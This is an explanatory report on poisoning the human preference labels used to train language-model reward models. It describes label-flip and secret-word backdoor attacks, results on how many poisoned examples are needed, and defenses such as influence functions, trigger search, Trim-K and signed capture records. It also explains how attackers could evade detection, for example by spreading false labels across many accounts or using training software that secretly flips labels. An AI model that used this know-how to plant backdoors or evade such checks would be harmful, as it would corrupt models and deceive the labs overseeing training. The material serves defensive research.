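A similar result holds for attackers who add data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of invented comparisons needed to make a model adopt a chosen way of answering. According to Yang and colleagues, these bounds imply that the number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

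This is compatible with the finding that 212 labels can reverse a reward model's judgments, because the targets are different. In the theory, the attacker wants to change behavior on prompts that honest people have also labeled, so the false labels have to outweigh the honest ones. In Rando and Tramèr's data, no honest label concerned a prompt with the secret word, so the reward model could learn from the poisoned labels without contradicting any honest ones.

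### How many random flips a reward model tolerates

Random flips put false labels in conflict with honest ones throughout the dataset. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the results. Wu then measured the average gap between each model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers in 8,552 unaltered test pairs.

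Flipping about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one halved the gap. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, changed much less. Flipping 10% of labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a similar result. In the 73% example, where the score difference is 1, flipping 23.5% of the labels at random lowers the better answer's win rate to 62% and halves the score difference to 0.5. Accuracy doesn't change, since the better answer still has the higher score. For answers that are 3 points apart, flipping about 15% of the labels halves the difference.

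Flipped labels can change a model in other ways that its accuracy doesn't show. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Some rankings became wrong and nearly as many became right, so accuracy barely changed. The models also relied more on answer length as more labels were flipped. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

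To test whether this matters in use, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the damaged reward models choose the best. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the choices. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the choices beat random picks, and at 50% they were no better than random. Yet the model trained with 50% of its labels flipped still gave its own choices higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a lab that watched only the damaged model's scores would have thought the process was working.

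Suppose 500 of 100,000 labels are false. If they were flipped at random, the better answer's win rate in the 73% example would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point. If all 500 concern prompts containing a secret word, they determine what the model learns about that word. An attack on a real topic would have an effect between these two, because some honest labels will cover the topic and contradict the false ones.

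The studies disagree about which pairs do the most damage when flipped. When Wu flipped 30% of labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while choosing those with the largest gaps left most of it intact. But Pathmanathan and colleagues did the most harm by flipping pairs on which the clean model strongly favored the chosen answer, and Rando and Tramèr gained little by choosing pairs with large gaps. These experiments differ in method and goal, so any of the results may not generalize. If Wu's result does, false labels on close pairs would be especially troubling, because honest people disagree most about those pairs.

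### Whether the share or the number matters

Most preference experiments report the share of poisoned data, but the effect may depend on the number of false labels instead. If it depends on the share, large labs are fairly safe, because poisoning 5% of a dataset of one million labels would take 50,000 false ones. That is the entire output of about 750 labelers at 67 comparisons each, the median in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. If it depends on the number, the roughly 2,100 false labels that worked for Rando and Tramèr might be enough. Those would make up only 0.2% of the data, and about 32 labelers could produce them.

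Outside preference training, recent evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

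Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating example answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a backdoor that made models start their answers with "Sure" became almost fully reliable at 20 to 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

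The evidence from preference training is thinner, but it weakly suggests that the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount. Two runs of PPO with 3% of the data poisoned exposed the model to triggered prompts more often than one run at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the share matters more. But the second run repeated prompts the model had already seen, which may teach it less than new ones would. The share could still plausibly matter more in PPO, because the model has to discover harmful answers by trial and error and gets few chances if triggered prompts are rare in a run of fixed length.

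None of these studies kept the number of poisoned preference labels fixed while adding honest ones. Until someone does, a lab can't assume that buying more labels will dilute a backdoor. It can be more confident that dilution will work against random errors and against attempts to change behavior that honest labels also cover, because in both the theory and Wu's results, their effect depends on the share of bad labels.

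Larger models don't seem to be safer in general. In Wu's experiment, the larger model tolerated more random flips, but Rando and Tramèr found no difference between 7B and 13B models for backdoors, and the effect of size in PoisonBench varied between model families. Two studies of other kinds of training found larger models more vulnerable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which fine-tuned small add-ons to a model, found that a 7B model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5B model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors grew stronger with each increase in model size from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters.

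### Current labs and real attacks

The largest model in these preference experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had 14 billion or fewer. Several experiments used the same public 2022 dataset from Anthropic, which contains many labels that other people would dispute. This noise could help an attacker hide false labels, though Rando and Tramèr suspect it also makes training more resistant to them. A lab with cleaner data and a much larger model might be easier or harder to poison.

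Labs also prefer labels on their own current model's answers, while these experiments used public datasets. If a lab supplies all the prompts, labelers can't add a secret word to them, although a topic or brand already in the prompts could still serve as a trigger. Later training on clean data may also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw one fade slowly this way, but they tested it in pretraining rather than preference training.

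Labs now do much of their training on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this training uses no outside preference labels, so there are none to poison. A vendor that sells the tasks could still poison the task data. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), a small amount of poisoned data planted a backdoor that bypassed a model's safety training, even though a program checked the answers.

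None of these studies describes a real attack through preference labels. Duan and colleagues call an attacker's access to the labeling workforce a premise of their study, "not a verifiable fact". Souly and colleagues say someone could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but they call the feasibility of this "less well studied". A successful backdoor would be hard to see in ordinary tests, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

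In the closest reported case, a contractor told Cox about choosing the worst answers on purpose. Those labels had no trigger and were probably less than 1% of the total, so they are unlikely to have made much difference.

Wu describes a scoring bug that accidentally corrupted many labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset. When its maintainers corrected the scores, the preferred answer changed in nearly half of the examples. The dataset had been public for months before someone found the bug by looking through the data by hand.

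## Finding poisoned labels and limiting their effect

A lab that suspects poisoning can look for the false labels or train the model in a way that limits their effect. Checking labelers one at a time often fails because an attacker can spread the false labels across many accounts.

### Spreading false labels over many accounts

Rando and Tramèr used 212 false labels to make a reward model misjudge most answers to prompts that contained a secret word. Suppose a lab buys 42,400 labels, 200 from each of 212 accounts, and honest labelers agree with a colleague on 73% of pairs. A reversed label agrees with the colleague only 27% of the time, so each one lowers an account's expected number of matches by 0.46. The actual number of matches varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.73 × 0.27), or about 6.3.

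| Accounts sharing the 212 false labels | False labels in each | Drop in each account's agreement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, if it supplied 212 labels instead of 200 | 212 | 15 |
| 2 | 106 | 7.8 |
| 10 | about 21 | 1.6 |
| 53 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 212 | 1 | 0.07 |

A checker would almost certainly notice a single account that supplied all the false labels. If the false labels were spread across ten accounts, about a dozen honest accounts would look just as bad by chance. If each account supplied one false label, the checker would need about 335,000 shared pairs per account for the gap to reach three standard deviations.

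The case against relying on tests of individual labelers has four premises:

1. Training ignores who gave a label, so 212 false labels have the same effect whether they come from one account or 212.
2. A test on one account can detect only what is unusual about that account's labels, so it weakens as the share of false labels in the account falls.
3. Honest labelers disagree often enough to hide a small share of false labels.
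4. The attacker can reach enough accounts.

If all four conditions hold, an attacker can make every account look normal without weakening the attack. The first three hold for most preference datasets, but the fourth depends on the attacker. A labeler would have to recruit accomplices or rent accounts, and each one adds cost and a risk of exposure. A data manager who can edit the vendor's file could flip the label in one row per account.

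Pooling all the accounts barely helps, because the whole dataset would contain about 98 fewer matches than expected, while chance alone produces a standard deviation of 91. Known-answer tasks don't help either if the attacker answers them honestly.

The argument doesn't apply to tests that group labels by content. If a second labeler judged only the 212 prompts containing the secret word, the agreement rate would be 27% instead of 73%, a gap of 15 standard deviations no matter how many accounts were involved. Such a test is hard to run because the checker doesn't know which prompts to group.

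### Estimating how each label moved the model

A simple way to look for suspicious content is to flag every label that contradicts a reward model. But if the model agrees with 73% of honest labels, it contradicts about 11,400 of them in this example, along with about 155 of the poisoned ones, so only 1.3% of the flags would be correct. *RLHFPoison* (2023) considered only a basic filter of this kind, based on the training loss, and called defense against such attacks "still a challenging research problem". Kusaka and colleagues note that existing defenses gave limited protection against label flips in earlier experiments.

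Duan and colleagues tried two detectors based on reward scores against their poisoned image pairs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the better detector caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, and the other caught 4.5%, slightly less than random flagging would. Their attack uses honest labels on specially made images, so the results may differ for flipped labels on text.

Influence functions ask a more specific question: how would the model's errors on a trusted set of labels change if one training label counted slightly more? The calculation uses gradients, which show how the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. The influence of a label is

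influence = −(gradient of the trusted set's loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's loss),

where H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A positive value means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set. Nobody has to retrain the model to calculate this, although for large models H has to be approximated.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers. In a second test, they flipped 4.17% to favor answers that flattered or agreed with the user. The trusted set for the first test contained pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, and the set for the second contained pairs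 in which they had preferred the less flattering one.

The method reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Most of the other scoring methods reached about 0.6.

An AUC of 0.80 is still too low to identify rare false labels reliably. If suspicion scores followed bell curves of equal width, the checker would flag about 69 of the 212 poisoned labels at a 5% false-alarm rate, along with 2,100 honest ones. This estimate may be optimistic, because Duan and colleagues' detectors did worse at low false-alarm rates than bell curves would predict from their AUC.

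The method could still help a lab decide which labels people should recheck. In Anthropic's original data, with no planted flips, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Most of the wrong labels are probably honest mistakes.

The trusted set is a bigger problem for detecting backdoors. A backdoor hardly affects ordinary prompts, so a trusted set without the secret word would probably show little harm from the poisoned labels. Influence functions work better when the lab suspects something specific, such as that someone is promoting a certain brand. The lab could then write honest comparisons about that brand and look for labels that push the model away from those judgments. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough in the length and flattery tests, but the pairs should resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took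 them from another dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62.

Checking several suspicions need not take much longer than checking one. For 100,000 training pairs, calculating and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, but the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. A lab could reuse the compressed gradients with a new trusted set. However, the planted flips imitated biased labelers rather than an attacker who knew about the test and chose flips to evade it.

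### Features inside the reward model

Another approach is to examine what the reward model responds to. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the reward model's internal activity as a combination of features. Only 64 of its 16,384 features are active at a time, and many of them respond to a recognizable kind of content, such as harmful or discriminatory text.

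The researchers looked for features that were much more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o then rated how closely the top features related to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the highest rating. Each preference pair scores higher when the chosen answer activates the safe features more, and the unsafe features less, than the rejected answer does. A low score means the label seems to favor the less safe answer.

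When new reward models were trained without the lowest-scoring 4% of about 102,000 pairs, accuracy on a standard safety test rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for a model with one billion parameters and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with three billion. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0% and 94.3%. The improvement is small but appeared in both models, and removing more pairs didn't increase it.

An attacker can use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring 0.5% of labels, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 83.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed. Flipping the same share of labels at random did no harm.

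In principle, a defender could find these flips easily, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of the score. The most damaging flips would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where the method removes pairs first. This assumes the features still work after the reward model trains on the poisoned data. The published tests measured the retrained models but not how many planted flips the method removed, so they give no detection or false-alarm rate. They also did not include an attacker who avoids the lowest scores by flipping only pairs that are nearly equal in safety.

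### Searching for a trigger

If an attacker uses a secret word as a trigger, that word appears repeatedly in the data alongside reversed preferences. A checker can list the uncommon strings in the prompts, delete each one, and have the reward model score the answers again. Deleting the string matters because a poisoned reward model scores answers in line with the false labels when the trigger is present, but scores them normally when it is absent.

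In the 212-label example, labels on prompts with a harmless string would contradict the reward model about 57 times, and labels on prompts with the trigger about 155 times. The gap is again about 15 standard deviations. If the checker tested 100,000 strings, a threshold of about 4.9 standard deviations would keep the probability of one or more false alarms by chance near 5%. About 30 poisoned prompts would then give the checker roughly even odds of finding the trigger. These figures are calculated, and a search of real data would probably produce more false alarms, because a reward model may be bad at judging the topics in which certain words appear. A person would therefore need to read the flagged prompts.

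The lab can also test the reward model directly by adding each suspicious string to ordinary test prompts. With 200 test pairs, a drop in accuracy as large as the one Rando and Tramèr measured would be about 10 standard deviations.

A more common trigger might still be detected. Rando and Tramèr tried six other strings, including a single dollar sign, and all of them worked on the reward model. If 400 honest prompts in the example also contained a dollar sign, the string would still stand out by almost 9 standard deviations. An attacker would do better to use a topic that people can describe in many different words. The checker would then have to group prompts by meaning, and labelers may have honest reasons to judge a topic differently from the reward model.

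### Retraining without one source

A lab that buys from several vendors, or knows which team produced each batch, can train one reward model on all the labels and another on all but one source's labels. It can then look for answers that the two models rank differently.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) offers indirect evidence that such a comparison could work. The attack adds preference pairs whose chosen answers mention a target, such as Pfizer or Coca-Cola, favorably or unfavorably. On ordinary test pairs from Anthropic's data, the clean and poisoned reward models were both correct 71.8% of the time. But when a poisoned answer was paired with an ordinary good one, the clean model scored the poisoned answer higher in 22% of pairs, and the poisoned model did so in 88%. Comparing the models on answers about the target would therefore have exposed an attack that average accuracy missed.

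A lab that doesn't know the target could have the two models rank many generated answers and read those on which they disagree most. Some disagreement is normal because removing any data changes a model. To measure how much is normal, the lab could also train 20 models, each with a different random set of labels removed that is as large as the suspected source. If the source were no different from a random set, removing it would have a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of changing the rankings more than every random removal does. This test takes 22 training runs, which may be affordable for small reward models but not for large ones.

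*Best-of-Venom* compared models trained with and without known poisoned data, so it didn't test whether a lab could find which of several sources was poisoned. An attacker could also defeat the comparison by spreading false labels across all the sources, much as they can across accounts.

Getting the data for different training stages from different sources can limit an attack even if nobody detects it. In *Best-of-Venom*, the attacker poisoned both the reward model's data and the examples used to fine-tune the main model. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned model's answers, it at first selected few of the available answers that mentioned the target. It did not select them often until they had become the majority. *Best-of-Venom* therefore recommends using a trusted source for the reward model's data, or separate sources for the two stages.

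### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Some defenses limit the effect of false labels without trying to identify them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, which removes the pairs whose labels would have the largest effect if someone had flipped them.

The proof covers log-linear models, a much simpler class than language models. Each answer, together with its prompt, becomes a fixed list of numbers, and training learns only how much weight to give each number. For these models, flipping a label always shifts its pair's gradient by the same amount, the property that Yang and colleagues had used to design attacks. Trim-K works as follows:

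1. For each pair, measure the distance between the two answers' lists of numbers and multiply it by a constant from DPO. The result, *s*, is exactly how far a flip would shift the pair's gradient. It is the same whichever answer the label favors, so an attacker can't change it by flipping the label.
2. Set an upper limit, *K*, on the number of false labels, and remove the *K* pairs with the highest scores.
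3. Train with ordinary DPO on the remaining *N* − *K* pairs.
4. Bound the remaining effect. If δ is the highest score left, up to *K* flips can shift the average gradient by at most *K*δ / (*N* − *K*).

For example, if there are 1,000 pairs, *K* is 50 and δ is 1, flips among the remaining pairs can shift the gradient by at most 50/950, or about 0.053.

Removing honest pairs also shifts the gradient, by at most (*K*δ + the sum of the removed scores) / *N*. If the removed scores average 1.5, this is (50 + 75)/1,000, or 0.125, which brings the total bound to 0.178. Without trimming, 50 flips could shift the gradient by at most 75/1,000, or 0.075. The bound a lab can calculate is therefore weaker for Trim-K than for ordinary DPO. This holds whenever δ is above zero, because the Trim-K bound includes the whole sum of the removed scores and adds to it. The actual shift may be much smaller if the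 removed pairs resemble the rest, but a lab can't check that without knowing the honest labels, so the theorem alone is no reason to prefer Trim-K to ordinary DPO.

The experiments had mixed results. Yang and colleagues used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained with ordinary DPO on the honest labels, measured by KL divergence, where 0 means no difference. Regularization is a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

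| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips with the highest scores | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with regularization | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with regularization | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

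Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. The targeted attack instead chose flips that together pushed the model toward a particular goal, and Trim-K removed only 42% of them. It also discarded 27,768 honest pairs and left the same number of false ones, which still made up a quarter of the data. The result was worse than with no defense. Regularization helped much more, and adding trimming to it gave a small improvement.

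The guarantee no longer holds if *K* is too low, but setting it too high makes the lab discard honest data unnecessarily. Trim-K's zero in the "no flips" column applies only if the lab knew to remove nothing. Removing 48,000 pairs from clean data gave a distance of 0.018. Giving high-scoring pairs less weight instead of deleting them reduced this to 0.007.

Against smaller attacks, these defenses can do more harm than good. Across three datasets, a targeted attack on 5% of the labels moved ordinary DPO by 0.010 to 0.015, while Trim-K with regularization ended up 0.024 to 0.039 away. The backdoor with 212 false labels involves 0.5% of the data. On this evidence, a lab mainly worried about a backdoor of that size has little reason to use Trim-K, especially since none of the attacks tested used a trigger.

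The theoretical bound applies to any choice of up to *K* flips, so it covers an attacker who knows about Trim-K. But the targeted attack in the experiments was not designed to evade trimming. An attacker who knew the method could favor flipping pairs just below the cutoff.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on a real language model, where the effect of flipping a label changes during training. In a test on a very small neural network with eight hidden units, Trim-K alone again did worse than no defense under a 30% targeted attack, with a distance of 0.297 compared with 0.213. Regularization alone reduced the distance to 0.141, adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.115, and also recalculating the scores during training reduced it to 0.106.

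### Why corrections for random noise can backfire

Most earlier methods for training on unreliable preference labels assume random errors or differences between groups of people. One of them corrects the loss for a known error rate, ε:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

If every label had the same independent chance of being wrong, the errors would cancel out on average. In the random-flip test, this correction cut the distance from 0.041 to 0.010, much better than Trim-K. But under the targeted attack, the distance was almost four times as large as with ordinary DPO.

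The formula helps explain why. In a log-linear model, the correction multiplies each flip's effect on the gradient by 1 / (1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 when ε is 30%. Magnifying random flips does little harm because they push the gradient in many directions and largely cancel, but targeted flips all push it the same way, so their magnified effects add up. Another method, which gives less weight to labels the model assigns low probability, also did badly under the targeted attack, with a distance of 1.066. Once the model has started to learn from the false labels, it can assign low probability to honest labels, which this method then gives less weight.

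WDPO, which was designed for differences between populations, did slightly better against the targeted attack than Trim-K with regularization. But its distance was about 0.1 in every test, even with no false labels, so a lab that used it on clean data would get a less accurate model.

### Separating the prompt from the label

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, the attacker writes the prompt and also chooses the answer. Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that these tasks could go to different people. They didn't test this, and the team that collected Anthropic's data hadn't tried it because the usual method gave good results.

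The idea should work well against a small group of labelers if the platform assigns prompts at random. Suppose 0.5% of labelers are malicious and together they write 212 prompts containing a secret word. On average, only about one of those prompts would go to another member of the group, and honest labelers would judge the rest. Their labels would train the reward model to ignore the word. To make the harmful answer win most comparisons, the group would have to supply more than half of the labels on prompts containing the word, so under random assignment it would need about half of the workforce.

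Random assignment also limits a labeler who waits for an existing topic or brand to appear instead of planting a word, because they judge only a small share of the prompts on any topic. The main drawback is that the second person has to read a prompt, and perhaps a long conversation, that someone else wrote. A lab that supplies all the prompts already separates prompt writing from labeling. This separation doesn't protect against someone who edits the finished file, since they can search for the prompts with the trigger and flip only those labels.

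## Checking a vendor that may itself be at fault

Someone who can edit a vendor's finished file may also be able to edit the evidence about it. When a labeler invents labels, the vendor's timing data, known-answer tasks and reviewers may expose the fraud. But a manager who invents labels can also invent plausible times, look up the answers to the known-answer tasks and write the quality report. A subcontractor can do much the same for the labelers it supplies, and an intruder with stolen passwords can change anything those passwords give access to.

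Asking the vendor for more data doesn't solve this problem. In a lawsuit excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, contractors allege that Mercor monitors their computers and shares the results with clients. Mercor disputes the claims in the suits against it. Even if a lab receives such monitoring data, the data can't clear the vendor of suspicion, because the vendor handled it first.

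### Fraud by supervisors and survey firms

Survey organizations face the same difficulty when they reinterview respondents to check interviewers' work. Supervisors often organize the reinterviews, so a supervisor who invents data is less likely to be caught than an interviewer. DeMatteis and colleagues know of no documented case of a falsified reinterview, but they recommend giving the job to staff who don't supervise anyone or don't work on the project. The lack of documented cases is only slightly reassuring, because nobody would find one without checking the reinterviews too.

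Koczela, Furlong and colleagues (2015) argue that research on invented data has focused too narrowly on interviewers. They looked for runs of identical answers across interviews in a 138-question survey. The longest run shared by two randomly chosen interviews was usually four to six answers, but some pairs matched on all 138. The long runs were concentrated under particular supervisors. This doesn't prove that the supervisors copied answers, since interviewers on the same team may have shared them.

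The best evidence about survey firms comes from PISA, an international study of school pupils. School principals fill in one of its questionnaires themselves, so no interviewer could invent the answers. *Detecting Fabricated Interviews Using the Hamming Distance*, by Blasius and Sausen, compared 17,809 of these questionnaires from 2009 using the Hamming distance, which is the number of questions, out of 202, on which two questionnaires differ.

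Across almost 159 million pairs, the two questionnaires differed on an average of 97 questions, but 354 pairs differed on 20 or fewer. In each of these 354 pairs, both questionnaires came from the same country, and three countries accounted for 290 of the pairs.

| Country | Identical pairs | Pairs with 1 to 5 differences | Pairs with 6 to 20 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 5 | 103 | 67 |
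| United Arab Emirates | 31 | 28 | 5 |
| Italy | 12 | 18 | 21 |

Pairs of Slovenian questionnaires differed on an average of 69 questions, with a standard deviation of 10.7. If the number of differences followed a bell curve, fewer than one pair would have differed on 20 questions or fewer, but 175 did. Blasius and Sausen conclude that employees of survey organizations copied records and then changed a few answers. A search for exact copies would have missed nearly all of these Slovenian pairs.

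They also consider an innocent explanation. Some Slovenian schools share a building, so staff may have used one questionnaire for two schools. They reject this because many pairs match on most questions but not all, which suggests that someone altered the copies. However, a principal in charge of two schools might honestly fill in two nearly identical forms, which would also explain the small differences. This is less likely in the United Arab Emirates, where 31 pairs matched on every question.

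The data can't show whether managers ordered the copying. In *Survey Says* (The Last Word on Nothing, 2015), Blasius imagines an employee who loses a box of completed questionnaires and copies one of the others 200 times to meet a deadline. *Fabrication of interview data* (Blasius, 2018) also reports signs of copying by survey staff in later data, from PISA 2012 and a study of adult skills.

An employee of a labeling vendor could copy labels from one account to another for the same reason. The lab can look for copied choices among accounts that judged the same tasks, and for nearly identical written explanations if the project collects them.

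### Tasks the vendor cannot recognize

A lab usually supplies the prompts and answers, so it can hide its own known-answer tasks in an order without telling anyone at the vendor which they are. Because the whole vendor is under suspicion, the lab can pool the results from all labelers. It would need about 210 hidden tasks to detect one labeler who invents a tenth of their labels, and with the same number spread across all labelers it can detect a vendor that invents a tenth of a whole order.

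Hidden tasks are much less effective against rare changes. If someone flipped 0.5% of the labels, accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, and the lab would need about 21,000 hidden tasks to detect the drop.

A lab can also send the same tasks to two vendors and compare how often each kind of answer wins. In the earlier brand example, flipped labels raised the brand's share of wins from 50% to 75% over 400 pairs. If an honest second vendor judged the same 400 pairs, the two vendors' results would differ by about 7.6 standard errors. The difference would fall to 1.7 standard errors if the second vendor judged only a random 5% of the order, because only about 20 of those pairs would concern the brand. The lab should therefore choose the shared tasks from topics that someone might want to influence.

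A disagreement between two vendors' labels doesn't prove that either vendor is at fault, or show which one. The vendors may have recruited labelers in different countries or explained the instructions differently. The lab can have its own staff judge the disputed pairs, though the staff's judgments may reflect their own tastes. Two vendors may also use the same subcontractor or the same labelers, so a false label could appear in both deliveries.

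### Recording each label when the labeler gives it

The lab can check more directly by comparing the delivered file with capture records, which are copies of the labels made when the labelers submitted them. If the lab runs the labeling interface, it can store each choice before anyone at the vendor can change it. This arrangement may be fairly common, since Mercor (2026) says many of its customers work on their own platforms.

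If the vendor runs the interface, the lab could require it to send each label directly to the lab or to an independent company. Another option is a digital signature, a code that software calculates from a record and a secret key. It would work like this:

1. When the labeler submits a choice, the software combines it with the task, both answers, the time and a running number.
2. It signs this record with the secret key.
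3. The lab later checks the signature on each delivered row. If someone has swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the signature no longer fits.

Gaps in the running numbers reveal missing rows, which signatures on the remaining rows can't do. The vendor must not have access to the secret key, because a manager or intruder who has it can sign altered labels. The lab also has to check signatures before it converts strength ratings into two-way choices, since the conversion changes the record.

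Capture records can reveal only changes made after the click. A labeler who clicks at random produces a fabricated label with a valid signature. Whoever controls the interface could also swap the two answers on the screen, so that the labeler's click on A selects B. The record should therefore include what was on the screen, and the lab should supply the software that creates the record.

### Sampling the delivered file

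A computer can compare every row with its capture record in seconds, so a lab with a complete set of records doesn't need to sample. Sampling is useful when each comparison takes work, for example if the record is a video of the labeler's screen.

Suppose someone altered 0.5% of the labels. The probability that a random sample of *n* labels contains no altered ones is 0.995ⁿ. For 598 labels this is just under 5%, so the lab has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered label.

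| Share of labels altered | Comparisons for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the dataset, as long as it is much larger than the sample. They also don't depend on whether the altered labels belong to one account or hundreds, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading them out. The lab should draw the sample after it receives the file, because a vendor that knew which labels the lab would check could leave those labels unaltered. Finding no mismatch doesn't rule out a smaller attack. If someone altered 0.1% of the labels, a sample of 598 would contain none of them 55% of the time.

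Relabeling the same 598 tasks would reveal almost nothing. Researchers and labelers agreed on about 63% of pairs in Anthropic's public preference data, according to Wu. At that rate, a second labeler would disagree with about 221 of the 598 labels, give or take about 12 by chance, even if nobody had altered any. Three flipped labels would add less than one disagreement on average.

A mismatch with a capture record is much stronger evidence, but it can still have an innocent cause, such as a faulty script or a reviewer who corrected a slip. A 1994 German survey is a useful comparison because its researchers had a population register that the interviewers didn't control. DeMatteis and colleagues describe how Achim Koch compared 3,505 interviews with the register and found 196 in which the person's age or sex didn't match. Follow-up by postcard, telephone and visits identified 45 invented interviews,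 51 with the wrong person and 31 with other false entries. DeMatteis and colleagues report no fault for the other 69 mismatches.

The labels can also change after the lab has checked the delivery. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies training software that secretly flips labels. The software searches the user's data for comparisons that contain hate speech and swaps the chosen and rejected answers in some or all of them. If the data contains nothing on the attacker's topic, the software behaves normally.

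They tested the attack on 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech. Flipping the labels on all the hate speech comparisons lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Flipping a quarter of those labels, or about 6% of the whole dataset, lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. The attacked reward models also gave higher scores to a set of texts related to hate speech, but this is weak evidence of harm, because only differences between a reward model's scores matter and separately trained models can have different average scores.

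Their stronger evidence comes from language models trained with the attacked reward models. A single clean reward model usually scored these models' answers lower, most clearly when the software had flipped every targeted label. But the language models had at most 762 million parameters, and no people judged the answers. The lesson for a lab is to compare the capture records with the labels that the training program reads, as well as with the delivered file.

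### Asking labelers about their work

A lab can also contact labelers directly. It should choose whom to contact and reach them without the vendor's help, perhaps through a message in the task itself, because a dishonest manager could supply a list of accomplices. Labelers may hesitate to criticize the company that pays them, so the lab would need to keep their answers confidential.

Wu's study gives a good reason to doubt what labelers say when they are shown some of their recorded choices and asked to confirm them. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and had each of them judge 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's data. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the answer the person had rejected.

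Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Participants probably noticed some of the 91% of swaps that went unchallenged. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had never objected described the swapping. Nobody asked participants directly whether the record was correct, and a direct question would probably have caught more swaps. However, participants saw the swapped answer about a second after choosing, while a lab would ask days or weeks later.

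If someone had altered 0.5% of the file and labelers disowned only 9% of the altered labels, a lab would have to ask labelers about roughly 6,700 labels for a 95% chance of at least one correct objection. If labelers also disowned 1% of their genuine labels, the lab would receive about 67 false objections and three correct ones. A labeler's confirmation is therefore weak evidence that a label is genuine.

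Written reasons have a similar weakness if the suspect controls the interface. A dishonest manager could flip a label, show the labeler the answer they rejected, and ask why it is better. Many labelers would write a sincere reason for the false label. In Wu's study, the reasons people gave for swapped answers were about as long as their other reasons and took about as long to write.

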